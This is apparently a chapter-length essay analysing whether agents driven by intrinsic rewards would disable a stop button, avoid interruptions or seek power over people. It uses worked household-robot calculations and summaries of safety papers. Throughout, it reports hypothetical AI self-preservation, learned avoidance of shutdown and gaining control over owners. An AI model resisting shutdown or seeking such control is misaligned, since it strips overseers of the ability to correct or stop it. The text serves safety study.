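In the theory of AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner, death is represented by missing probability. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers as possible environments stop producing output at some point, and no procedure can identify and remove all of them. For example, AIXI might give a probability of 0.6 to hearing a beep and 0.3 to hearing nothing, which leaves 0.1 missing.

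Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, interpret the missing 0.1 as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximising reward treats this possibility exactly like an absorbing state with a reward of zero. Nobody has to program the agent with an idea of death or set the value of death to zero.

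Adding the same amount to every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best, but it can when death is always worth 0. Suppose an agent expects 0.5 points per step, with γ at 0.9, so that living on is worth 5. If the designer subtracts 1 from every reward, living on is worth −5, which is worse than death. Martin and colleagues prove that an ideal agent that knows its environment avoids certain death when rewards can't be negative, and seeks it when they are all negative. To prevent the reversal, the designer would have to add an explicit death state and subtract 1 from its reward too. Death would then be worth −10, and the agent would prefer to live.

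This result applies differently to the intrinsic objectives in the earlier sections. Suppose death counts as zero reward. Information gain and empowerment can't be negative, and neither can path occupancy with its usual weights, so an agent that maximizes any of these never does better by dying. A homeostatic agent that is penalized for distance from its set points never gets a positive reward, so dying is never worse for it than living on. A designer could reverse either preference by changing a constant.

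Martin and colleagues suggest that designers could use negative rewards as a tripwire. An agent might then destroy itself once it was competent enough, before it became a threat. They acknowledge that such an agent would be a safety risk and that giving it a safe way to self-destruct would be hard. The agent might, for instance, damage things around it or provoke people into destroying it.

AIXI has to learn how dangerous its environment is, but it can't learn from its own death. Suppose the household robot starts out considering two possibilities equally likely. Either people stop robots for good with a 10 percent chance at each step, or they never stop them. After surviving 10 steps, the robot gives the dangerous possibility a probability of 26 percent, and after 50 steps about half a percent. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying falls to zero over time,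 however high the true chance is.

This applies only to the actions an agent takes. An agent that never jumps off a cliff can go on believing that a jump would kill it. Similarly, a robot that nobody has ever switched off may stop guarding against its off switch because it no longer expects anyone to press it. That safety would be fragile, since the robot might see its owner switch off another machine and expect the same to happen to it.

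Researchers also dispute whether the missing probability has anything to do with death. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter, who was also an author of the earlier paper, say they know of no strong argument that it tends to match a chance of dying. They find it equally natural to read the missing probability as ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses have stopped making predictions. This weakens the claim that AIXI has beliefs about its death, but not the theorem about an absorbing state worth zero, a kind of state that many designers of real agents use on purpose.

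### One robot and one stop button

To compare the objectives, suppose a person has a 10 percent chance of pressing a button at the end of each step, which would stop the robot for good. The discount factor is 0.9. The robot can spend one step disabling the button. Nobody presses it during that step, and afterwards nobody can stop the robot. The table shows the expected total score for each objective except empowerment, for which it shows the score of a single state. The figures are calculated from the formulas for this imaginary case, not measured in an experiment.

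| Objective | Leaves the button alone | Disables it | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival, 1 point per step | 5.3 | 10 | Disabling |
| Empowerment over one step, in bits | 1.8 | 2 | Disabling |
| Empowerment over ten steps, in bits | 0.7 | 2 | Disabling |
| Path occupancy, in bits | 8.3 | 18 | Disabling |
| Curiosity, constant reward | 5.3 | 9 | Disabling |
| Curiosity, reward halves with each lesson | 1.68 | 1.64 | Leaving |
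| Homeostasis, "off" counts as on target | −5.3 | −10 | Leaving |
| Homeostasis, battery counts as flat when off | −176 | −10 | Disabling |

If a robot earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps running, a chance of being switched off lowers its expected total. With a 10 percent chance at each step that someone presses its off button, and future rewards discounted by 10 percent per step, that total is 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² and so on, or about 5.3. Disabling the button raises it to 10. The robot keeps earning reward while it disables the button, so it would score higher by doing so however small the chance of a press.

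A robot that can reliably reach four places has 2 bits of empowerment if nobody interferes. A 10 percent chance of being stopped cuts this to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 bits. If it faces that chance at each of ten steps, its chance of never being stopped is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, which leaves 0.7 bits. These figures treat "off" as a single outcome wherever the robot stops. If the place where it stopped also counted, it would lose less empowerment.

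The result changes if the robot controls the switch and nobody else presses it. "Off" is then a fifth outcome that the robot can choose, and its empowerment rises to log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. Disabling the switch would lose it 0.3 bits, so the robot has a reason to keep the switch working. Empowerment has the same flaw here as in the block world, where the agent counted holes it could never climb out of. Sustainable empowerment would not count "off", because the robot can't return from it. The extra option also doesn't help the owner stop the robot. If a person can press the button too, with the same 10 percent chance, the robot has about 1.9 bits and would still gain by preventing the person from pressing it.

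**Path occupancy.** Suppose the robot always has four actions, one of which disables the stop button and has no effect once the button is disabled. Only the variety of its actions counts, so β is 0. With the button disabled, the robot's future is worth 20 bits. Disabling it at once is worth 18 bits, because the first step is predictable and adds nothing. Never disabling it is worth 8.3 bits, because the robot would have only three actions to vary and would keep risking a stop.

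The best policy earns slightly more, 18.4 bits, by choosing partly at random whether to disable the button. Under the formula of Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, it disables the button with a probability of about 0.74 at each step, compared with 0.25 for a robot that acts at random. With β at 1, the robot also earns reward for uncertainty about whether the button will be pressed, and the probability falls to about 0.64.

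Even the random robot would disable the button before anyone stopped it about 77 percent of the time, because at each step it has a 25 percent chance of disabling the button and a 7.5 percent chance of being stopped. The occupancy robot would do so about 97 percent of the time. Finding the button disabled in three runs out of four would therefore be no evidence that a robot was protecting itself. A tester would need to compare the robot with one acting at random.

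**Curiosity.** If the robot earns 1 point for what it learns at every step, leaving the button alone is again worth 5.3. Disabling the button is still better even if it teaches the robot nothing, because the robot then starts earning just one step later, for a total of 0.9 × 10 = 9.

But curiosity rewards often run out. If each lesson is worth half as much as the one before, the robot's expected score is 1.68 points if it starts learning at once and 1.64 if it disables the button first. Learning at once remains the better choice at every later step, because everything the robot could still earn has shrunk in proportion. Disabling the button gives a higher score only if each lesson is worth more than about 58 percent of the one before.

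If a robot rewarded for prediction error keeps getting reward from a noisy television, it has a lasting reason to stay switched on. A robot rewarded for information gain has less reason to stay on as it learns, although a house with people in it may take a very long time to learn.

The margin in the halving example is also small. A robot that has never touched the button might learn something by disabling it. If that earned even a twentieth as much reward as its first ordinary lesson, disabling the button would earn more in total than leaving it alone.

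**Homeostasis.** Suppose the robot's drive averages 1 while it is running, so it loses 1 point per step. If the designer treats "off" as having every variable at its set point, being stopped ends the losses. The robot then scores higher if it leaves the button alone, and higher still if it presses the button itself.

If the formula still applies after shutdown and the battery goes flat, "off" is the worst state the robot can reach. In the earlier example, a flat battery gave a drive of 36. For simplicity, suppose the battery goes flat immediately. The robot then expects to lose 176 points if it leaves the button alone and 10 if it disables the button.

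A designer could instead reward reductions in drive, as Keramati and Gutkin do, and give no reward after shutdown. This has the same effect as freezing the robot's variables at their last values. A robot shut down at its set point misses no reward, while one shut down at 30 percent charge misses the 9 points it could have earned by charging. Rewarding reductions and penalising deviations favour the same behaviour in a running robot, but they can lead it to treat its off switch differently.

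### What decides the answer

Whether these robots would let someone stop them depends on how the designer scores being switched off, how far ahead the robots plan, and how fast their reward runs out. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) explains that many decision problems represent shutdown as an absorbing state. Agents tend to avoid such states because they close off every other option, and only an unusual reward function makes shutdown attractive. If the designer instead models shutdown as an overnight pause, after which the robot continues with its memory intact, it loses much less by being switched off.

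A short horizon helps only if the robot must give up some reward to disable the button. The robot with a constant curiosity reward would leave the button alone if γ were below about 0.76, because the reward it would lose in the step spent disabling the button would outweigh the future reward it would protect. The survival robot would lose no reward by disabling the button, so it would do so at any γ above zero.

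A designer might try to make the robot indifferent to being shut down by giving it, when someone presses the button, as many points as it would have expected from continuing to run. The survival robot would then expect 10 points whether or not it disabled the button. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that the simplest form of this idea is fragile. The agent allows the shutdown if avoiding the button would slightly lower its score, but it takes the button apart if it can put the parts to slightly better use.

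A theorem by Elliott Thornley shows that the problem affects any agent that meets certain conditions. As Thorstad (2026) sets them out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the agent must, roughly, have consistent preferences, plan ahead, and care about the results of tampering with the shutdown button but not about the tampering itself. If such an agent prefers what happens with or without a press, it reliably causes or prevents the press accordingly. The occupancy robot is a partial exception, because its reward for unpredictable actions keeps it from doing anything reliably. A later section covers attempts to train agents to be neutral about how long they run.

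Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what an agent learns when someone asks it to stop. The request is evidence that continuing could be harmful, and an agent that cares about people's wishes has a reason to comply. Thorstad compares this to a dog that would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

This objection is much weaker for agents driven only by the objectives in the table, because none of those formulas includes what people want or whether anyone gets hurt. The household robot treats a person saying "stop" only as evidence that someone is more likely to press the button, which makes disabling the button more urgent. The objection is stronger for an agent whose reward depends on people, or one that has otherwise learned to care about their wishes. Thorstad also mainly disputes the claim that an agent would resist being stopped while causing a global catastrophe,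 and the example above doesn't support a claim that strong.

### When interruptions teach avoidance

The calculations assume that the robot knows what the button does. A robot that learns by trial and error could come to avoid the button without knowing this. Suppose its owner often pauses it for a few minutes, and one day it happens to park with the button against a wall. It runs for longer than usual and collects more reward, so its learning rule makes parking there more likely. After enough repetitions, the robot nearly always parks with the button out of reach.

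Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* describes a warehouse robot with an external reward. It earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it in, so it earns nothing. Carrying boxes now earns only 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors and avoid the more important job, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

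To prevent this, Orseau and Armstrong treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, rather than as part of its environment. During an interruption, the agent takes actions someone else has chosen, such as stopping or backing away from an edge. They call an agent *safely interruptible* if, despite being interrupted, it eventually learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Such an agent has no reason to avoid or seek interruptions.

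Whether an agent has this property can depend on a detail of its learning rule. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate how much reward each action will lead to. After each step, they adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes it. If someone forces the agent to stop, the estimate still reflects what it could have done.
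- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next. If that action is a forced stop, the lost reward lowers the estimate, and the agent learns to stay away from places where people interrupt it.

Orseau and Armstrong illustrate the difference with a small example in which the discount factor γ is 0.5. The agent can earn 1 point per step by going through a place where it may be interrupted, or 0.9 by staying away. Without interruptions, the first plan is worth 2 and the second 1.8. If someone interrupts the agent at least half the time, the first plan is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes the interruptions into account therefore stays away, while a safely interruptible one keeps to the first plan.

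"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions. Sarsa is not, but it can be made so if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one forced by the interruption. The paper also proves a weaker form of this property for an ideal agent that can learn any deterministic computable environment. This is good evidence that even a very capable agent can learn from interruptions without learning to avoid them. The paper leaves open whether the same can be done for methods that adjust a policy directly.

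The conditions for these proofs exclude much of what matters for the household robot. For Q-learning and Sarsa, every state must remain reachable from every other, so the proofs cover repeated pauses but not a permanent stop. The reward must also be a fixed function of what the agent observes. A reward for keeping the battery near a target level can meet this condition, but a curiosity reward that shrinks as the agent learns does not. A robot driven by curiosity might even seek out interruptions while they are still new to it.

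Another condition is that the agent must sometimes ignore the button so that it can explore enough. In the proof for the ideal agent, the chance that it ignores the button after t steps is 1/log(t + 1). This chance approaches zero over time but is still about 7 percent after a million steps, so an owner could not rely on the button to stop a robot at the top of the cellar stairs.

The closest existing experiment to the stop-button example uses external reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) includes a world in which an agent heading for a goal has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted on the way. The agent can take a longer path to step on a button that disables the interruption, which earns it the highest expected reward. The same world could test an agent driven by curiosity, empowerment or any of the other formulas, but no published experiment appears to have given a stop button to an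 agent without external reward.

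## Does maximising an intrinsic objective lead to seeking power over people?

A robot that disables its stop button protects control it already has. It might also try to gain control, for example by taking keys and chargers that belong to other people, or by getting people to do what it needs. None of the formulas in the earlier sections mentions power over people, so a prediction that these robots would seek it needs an argument. The argument has four premises:

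1. The objective gives a higher score to states in which the agent has more options, information or security.
2. The agent plans well enough to find those states.
3. People hold or limit some of what it needs to reach them.
4. Nothing in the objective counts against taking it.

If all four are true, the agent has a reason to gain control beyond what people gave it, and its objective gives it no reason to hold back.

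### Where the premises hold

Empowerment satisfies premise 1 by definition, because it measures an agent's options. Path occupancy rewards having many actions to choose from, and a self-preservation objective rewards security. A curious robot is rewarded for gaining information, but only until nothing is left to learn, and it needs options only to reach something new.

It is less clear whether a homeostatic objective leads to seeking power over people. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues that an agent with more control over its environment can expect to keep its internal state in range for longer, because it has more ways to avoid harm. This is plausible, but the benefit of additional control shrinks quickly, as the example of the spare chargers showed.

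Even a robot that maximises empowerment may find enough options in a harmless place. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent absorbed by a single object that it can put into many states, and compares it to a person hooked on a computer game.

Premise 2 depends more on the agent's abilities than on its objective. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) gives an example that we can adapt to the house. One corridor leads to two rooms with ordinary doors, and another leads to one open room and two rooms with combination locks. A robot that doesn't know the combinations can reach more rooms from the first corridor, but one that knows them can reach more from the second. So the fact that a robot ignores the locked rooms is poor evidence about what it would do once it had learned more.

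Premise 3 is true in almost any house, because people hold the keys and control the electricity. It may be false in a sealed simulation, or for a robot whose owner has already given it everything it can use. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad also mentions an argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering people might close off some of the agent's options by leaving fewer agents to interact with. This matters most for a curious robot, because people are among the hardest things in a house to learn to predict.

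All the objectives satisfy premise 4 in their basic form, because none includes what other people lose. A designer can change this. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), for example, proposes an objective that rewards an agent for people's power. Thorstad objects more generally that an agent can find something useful without being willing to take it. Thorstad's example is that money would help with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. This is a good objection to claims about all intelligent agents, but it gives little reassurance about a robot that maximises only information gain.

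Premise 4 still doesn't give the robot a motive to harm anyone. Picking a lock takes time that a curious robot could spend learning about an open room, so it would pick the lock only if the room behind it were worth the delay. Under this argument, the robot would therefore seek power only where control brings more reward than the alternatives.

### A theorem about most reward functions

Turner and colleagues asked what an optimal agent would tend to do if we didn't know its reward function. They measure the power of a state s by how much reward an optimal agent could get from there, averaged over many possible reward functions R:

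POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V\*(s) − R(s)]

V\*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can expect from s under R. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer change. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is permanently off receives the reward of the "off" state, which is 1/2 on average. A robot that can move freely between two rooms can settle in the better one, so its average reward is 2/3. With three rooms, the average is 3/4.

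These figures depend on how we draw the rewards. To avoid this, Turner and colleagues define "most" over every possible way of assigning the same set of rewards to the states. If the robot can end up off, in the kitchen, in the hall or in the study, four different rewards can be assigned in 24 ways. The highest reward falls on "off" in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18. If only the long-run average reward matters, three quarters of these reward functions therefore favour staying on.

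Under the general theorem, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many shuffles favour the first action as the second. The exact conditions are stricter when the agent discounts future rewards. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possible futures. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many unrelated to the game's score.

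Seeking power in this sense can also look like caution. For example, most reward functions favour not breaking a vase straight away, because the robot can break it later but can't repair it once broken.

The choice with more power is not always the best one for most reward functions, so the theorem is not true by definition. Suppose a hallway leads to three rooms, and a shortcut leads to only two of them but gets there sooner. With random rewards and a very long horizon, the hallway has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. Yet the shortcut is the best choice for two thirds of reward functions, because it reaches the best room sooner whenever that room is one of its two.

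Turner and colleagues' proofs cover optimal agents that can see the full state of a finite world. From these proofs, they conjecture that far-sighted agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they say that they do not yet understand when seeking power leads an agent to disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power.

### One formula instead of many

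A count over many reward functions is most useful when nobody knows the real one. Turner and colleagues note that people might not know the exact form of an agent's intrinsic motivation. But the household robot's designer has the formula and can work out directly what it rewards.

The battery target gives each state a fixed reward, so the theorem can apply to it, and most ways of shuffling those rewards would favour staying on. But many of the shuffled versions would be absurd, such as one that gives the highest reward for 3 percent charge. As the stop-button example showed, the robot does better under the real formula to leave the button alone if "off" counts as on target, however many other formulas would favour disabling it.

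The theorem applies less well to curiosity and path occupancy because it assumes that each state has a fixed reward. The curiosity reward changes with what the robot has learned, and the path occupancy reward changes with the robot's policy.

The theorem is unnecessary for empowerment, because the formula already gives higher scores to states with more options. Empowerment and POWER can also disagree. Suppose a robot in one house can go through the kitchen, which always leads to the garage, or the hall, which always leads to the garden. In another house, it can reach either destination by either route. Both houses have two possible destinations, so empowerment over the whole trip is 1 bit in each. POWER is typically higher in the second house, because the robot can choose the better route and the better destination separately.

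A trained agent may have learned to pursue something other than what the formula specifies, so reading the formula may not be enough to predict its behaviour. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, give the example of CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

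Krakovna and Kramar consider all the goals that would explain an agent's behaviour in training. In a new situation, the agent can shut down or continue to states that it can keep revisiting. If there are nine such states, at least nine times as many of these goals favour continuing as favour shutting down. However, Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a single goal, chosen at random from those that fit its training. They also assume a long horizon, rewards that are never negative, and a new situation from which the agent can't reach any state it saw in training. A robot that loses points for every deviation from its battery target would violate the assumption about rewards.

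### How much the theorems support

Thorstad separates three claims: power would help agents achieve many goals, many agents would pursue it, and many would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Evidence for the first claim is not evidence for the third. Even a proof that most agents avoid shutdown would fall far short of establishing the third, because a robot can block its stop button without trying to take control of the household.

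Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can enter but never leave. By Turner and colleagues' way of counting states, most reward functions would now favour going there. If agents would go, designers could easily solve the problem by adding Dreamland. If agents would instead treat Dreamland as another way of being off, the number of states would be a poor guide to their behaviour.

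Dreamland might work surprisingly well on a robot that maximises empowerment, because a dream in which it could call up any of a million useless images would give it about 20 bits of empowerment in a single step. But the robot would have a reason to protect the computer running the dream. A robot rewarded for information gain, by contrast, would have no reason to stay in the dream once it knew how the images worked.

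Thorstad's most important objection is to the shuffling. Someone who would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her would prefer robbery if we swapped the values they place on the two acts, but this doesn't show that they were close to being a robber. An agent's real values come from its design and training, not from a shuffle. This is another reason to examine the formula of an intrinsic objective directly.

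Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals. Here an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for different outcomes. If one choice offers everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to take it. If that choice expands the agent's possibilities in every direction, the agent will almost certainly take it, and may accept some risk to do so. Survival and free information count as power because a surviving agent can usually still do nothing, and an informed one can ignore what it has learned.

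Most real choices are harder to rank, because they open some possibilities and close others. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets an agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25 percent, leaving the others at about 8 percent each. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster prefers the first choice, while an agent that wants only one particular outcome prefers the second, because it gives that outcome a 25 percent chance instead of 11.

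A homeostatic robot near its set point resembles the first agent, because it mainly needs protection from rare shortages. A curious robot in a familiar house is more like the second, because it has few places left where it can learn anything. We could not predict which keys either robot would take just from knowing that both benefit from power.

Tarsney expects the general argument for power-seeking to predict more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would serve almost any goal, and less when many agents hold each other in check and seeking power is risky. A household robot is normally in the second situation, so its surroundings and the formula for its intrinsic objective are a better guide to whether it will seek power than the general theorem is.

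### Would curiosity alone be enough?

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) go further in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, arguing that an ideal agent's power-seeking can come directly from its drive to reduce uncertainty and keep its options open, as well as from its pursuit of reward. They extend the concern to an AI scientist driven purely by curiosity.

Their argument uses Self-AIXI, a version of the ideal agent AIXI that learns by predicting its own actions instead of searching through every possible plan. It keeps a weighted mixture of policies. Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty for the difference between this mixture and the optimal policy, and relate the penalty to empowerment:

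variational empowerment = empowerment − difference between the policies

As the agent learns, the difference falls to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi treat this reduction as equivalent to maximising variational empowerment, and conclude that AIXI itself maximises empowerment.

This step does not work. Variational empowerment is an estimate that depends on an inference model, which plays the same role as the skill classifier described earlier. The equation maximises over inference models, and true empowerment is a separate term. Improving the model makes the estimate more accurate but does not move the agent to a state with more empowerment.

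Suppose the robot is in a pantry from which it can reach two places, so its true empowerment is 1 bit. At first its model is poor and gives an estimate of 0.3 bits. With practice, the estimate rises to 1 bit, the most it can be in the pantry. The robot has then maximised variational empowerment in Hayashi and Takahashi's sense without leaving the pantry, even if its true empowerment would be 3 bits in the hall. To show that the robot would go to the hall, Hayashi and Takahashi would need to show that it favours actions that lead to states with higher true empowerment.

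Hayashi and Takahashi's way of matching the two theories also has a problem. They substitute the agent's policy for the inference model, but an inference model infers past actions from their outcome, whereas a policy chooses actions from what has happened so far. An agent can predict its own next action well without controlling what follows. For example, a robot that always turns left could predict its own actions perfectly in a crate where turning has no effect.

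The penalty, which the original Self-AIXI did not have, may not affect what the agent does. Hayashi and Takahashi acknowledge that in many practical cases it is the same for every action. In those cases it doesn't change which action the agent chooses, so it can't drive the agent to seek power.

The example of power-seeking assumes what the equations were meant to prove. An agent chooses between two regions with the same immediate reward, and it prefers the one that gives it more control because it was already designed to seek empowerment. A curious agent would not necessarily make the same choice, since the key to a familiar room offers more options but no new information.

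The paper reports no experiments. Self-AIXI also maximises external reward, so even a successful proof would not directly cover an agent driven by curiosity alone. The weaker claim that a curious agent may need power as a means to learn is still plausible. An AI scientist could learn more with a larger laboratory, and might try to get one if its questions were worth the effort.

### When a means becomes an end

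Training could also lead an agent to seek power for its own sake. Suppose a curious robot often needs a key before it can explore a new room. Each time it learns something in a new room, its learning rule may strengthen the actions that came before, including fetching the key. If keys help in enough different situations, the robot might learn to collect them even when they open nothing new.

An agent that first seeks power as a means may come to seek it as an end. Some safety researchers compare this to money, which people first want for what it can buy but may keep accumulating with no plans to spend it. Such an agent might keep reserving a little more money or computing power than its work required, even without a plan to take over. But a sensible agent also keeps reserves against bad luck, so a stockpile alone doesn't show that power has become an end.

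*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes an experiment in which an agent learned to open chests with keys. In a new environment with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. This shows that a simple agent can keep pursuing a means after it stops serving its original purpose. But the agent had an external reward, and there were no people to take keys from. Thorstad doubts that systems trained on a broad range of human knowledge would make such crude mistakes.

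A better test would be to train two groups of robots with the same curiosity reward, one in houses where keys open new rooms and the other in houses where they don't. The researchers would then put both groups in a familiar house with every door open and subtract some reward whenever a robot picked up a key. If only the robots trained with useful keys kept collecting them, even after they had time to notice the keys were useless, this would be evidence that keys had become an end in themselves. Repeating the test with money, tools and computing power would show whether the robots had learned to pursue power in general or just keys.

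An agent that learns to seek resources as a means may come to seek them as an end. This matters most for agents driven by curiosity or homeostasis, whose rewards can run out. For example, a robot that learned to take chargers during shortages might keep taking them even when it has all the charge it needs. An agent rewarded for empowerment can seek options without any such change, because having options is already its objective.

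### Control over a house and control over people

A robot can gain control over its surroundings without gaining any over people, for instance by learning to open a door that its owner lets it use. It gains control over people if it can determine what they do or stop them from acting against it. The case for this differs between the objectives:

| Objective | Control over surroundings | Control over people |
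|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | Follows from the formula, up to the limits set by the horizon and sensors | Can raise the score directly if people's actions affect what the robot observes |
| Path occupancy | Useful for survival and for having more actions to choose from | Useful if people restrict its actions; if β is positive, unpredictable people can raise the score |
| Curiosity, as information gain | Useful for reaching things it has yet to learn | Useful if people block access, but making them predictable leaves less to learn |
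| Homeostasis | Useful for securing supplies, with quickly shrinking benefits | Useful if people could cut off supplies |
| Self-preservation | Useful if it lowers the risk of being stopped or destroyed | Useful if people could stop or change the robot |

Of the intrinsic objectives, empowerment is the most directly linked to control over people. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that other agents' unpredictable behaviour can lower an agent's empowerment, while regular or submissive behaviour can leave it high. An owner who put the robot in a random place one time in five would reduce its empowerment as much as the slippery floor did.

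An owner who never interfered would not lower the robot's score, but an obedient owner would raise it. Suppose the robot can either move to one of four new places or make one of four requests. If its owner ignores every request, there are five possible outcomes, including no change, and the robot's score is about 2.3 bits. If its owner always does as it asks, and each request has a different result, there are eight outcomes and the score is 3 bits. The increase is the same whether the owner is happy to help or afraid to refuse.

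Power of this kind need not take anything away from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would go along with anyone who suggested something else, so each has complete power over the order. Conflict begins when people want different things and stop giving way, because then one person can be sure of getting their choice only if the others can't block it.

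In the simulation by Shah and colleagues, the stronger pendulum held the weaker one down without being rewarded for it. To manipulate people, however, a robot would also have to model how they respond. For the other objectives, people matter mainly because of what they have, what they can prevent or what the robot can learn from them. A homeostatic robot with its own reliable charger would have much less reason to control its owner, whereas a robot that maximises empowerment could still gain from an owner who did whatever it asked.

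## What changes when the agent never stops learning

The behaviour of an agent that keeps learning can change even if its reward formula and surroundings stay the same. For example, a robot that ignores its owner's keys for a month may start taking them in its second year.

### How behaviour drifts

Suppose a curious robot earns 1/√n points on its nth visit to a place, and its owner keeps the study locked. Picking the lock takes ten steps that earn nothing, and visiting the ten new places inside takes ten more steps that earn 1 point each, for a total of 10. When the robot has visited everywhere else in the house only once, it can earn about 14 points by spending those 20 steps in the open rooms, so it leaves the lock alone. After 99 visits to each place, 20 steps in the open rooms earn only about 2 points, so the robot does better by picking the lock, even though a test in its first week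 would have shown it ignoring the lock.

A fixed battery target does not change as the robot learns. The true empowerment value of a place does not change either, but a robot that estimates this value from its own skills will score the garage higher once it has learned to open the garage door.

The robot's actions also affect what it learns next. Suppose one of two identical robots opens a kitchen drawer on its first morning, while the other rolls into the hall. The drawer contains new objects, so the first robot's learning rule makes it more likely to open things, and it moves on to cupboards and then doors. The other gets better at moving through crowded rooms. Each skill leads to experience that teaches further skills, so a small accident can grow into a lasting difference, and we may learn little about one robot by testing the other. A robot may also never find out that a room it avoids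 has become safe.

The robot may also forget safety rules it learned early on, because a neural network uses the same weights for many behaviours. Suppose the robot learned in the factory to stop when a child comes near, and then spends a year in a house without children. Each new lesson adjusts the weights to suit that house, and nothing there corrects the robot if it gets worse at stopping for children. Researchers call severe cases *catastrophic forgetting*.

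A rule can also fail while the robot still remembers it. Suppose the designer subtracts 5 points for entering the locked study. After 99 visits to every other place, breaking in earns 8 points more than staying out, so the penalty no longer stops the robot.

### When a network stops being able to learn

Drift may slow down by itself, because neural networks that train for a long time often get worse at learning anything new, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. In *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Juliani and Ash (2024) trained agents to collect blue jewels and avoid red ones in a small grid world. Training lasted ten rounds, and they compared agents that kept their weights between rounds with agents that started each round afresh. When every round used 100 new layouts, the agents that kept their weights did clearly worse by the end. The new layouts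 were of the same kind as the old ones, so one might have expected the earlier training to help.

Agents that had lost plasticity tended to have larger weights and more "dead" units (artificial neurons stuck at zero). Some of the most effective remedies kept pulling the weights back towards their starting values or towards new random ones. Two such methods also improved the score of a curious agent playing Montezuma's Revenge. The agent used random network distillation and saw new kinds of images as it discovered new rooms.

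Loss of plasticity both helps and harms safety. The behavior of a robot that can hardly learn any more is less likely to drift, so old test results stay valid for longer. But its owner can't teach it to stop at a new glass door, and if it has already learned to park with its off switch against the wall, retraining may not break the habit.

Loss of plasticity could keep a curious robot returning to places it already knows. Random network distillation gives less reward for familiar places only because its predictor network keeps learning. If the predictor lost its plasticity, a place the robot discovered afterwards might keep producing reward however often the robot returned. This is only a prediction, because Juliani and Ash measured the game score rather than the curiosity reward.

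The remedies have their own risk. Pulling weights back towards random values keeps a network flexible, but it could gradually weaken a safety rule that the robot no longer practises.

### Influencing and being influenced

Plasticity can also describe an agent's behaviour rather than its network. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the information that flows from an agent's observations into its later actions. Empowerment is the information that flows from the agent's actions into its later observations. The environment's output is the agent's input, and vice versa, so the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. A robot with frozen weights can be plastic in this sense because it can still respond to what it sees.

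Abel and colleagues show that an agent can't maximise both plasticity (how much its observations influence its actions) and empowerment (how much its actions influence its observations) over the same period. The two add up to the total information that its actions and observations share, and the number of possible actions limits that total. For a robot with four possible actions, the total is at most 20 bits over ten steps. If the robot uses all 20 to control what it observes, nothing it observes during those steps can influence what it does. The limit applies to the control the robot exerts, not to the options it could have used. An agent can alternate between periods of high plasticity and periods of high empowerment.

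Plasticity counts influence on the agent from any source, so a more plastic agent is not necessarily easier to correct. Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, calculated the behaviour of an agent that maximises plasticity. In a world with two states and two actions, it reached about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment. In a larger world, it could choose between a room where it moved freely and one where every move had a random result, and it headed for the random one. A household robot with this objective might respond to television static as readily as to its owner.

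### Selection without a reward

*Artificial Id* (Shkolnikov, 2026) studies controllers that receive no reward, external or intrinsic. Each controller steers a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish that contains food. A weak built-in force pushes the body towards a rough estimate of the food's location, and the controller adds its own force.

A controller operates the body until its internal clock runs out, which takes twenty times longer near food. A mutated copy of a randomly chosen surviving controller then takes over the body, which keeps its position and speed. Controllers that stay near food therefore tend to leave more copies, although no controller can observe its clock and none receives a score. Shkolnikov ran 2,048 lineages of controllers in parallel for 100 lifetimes and repeated each condition with three random seeds.

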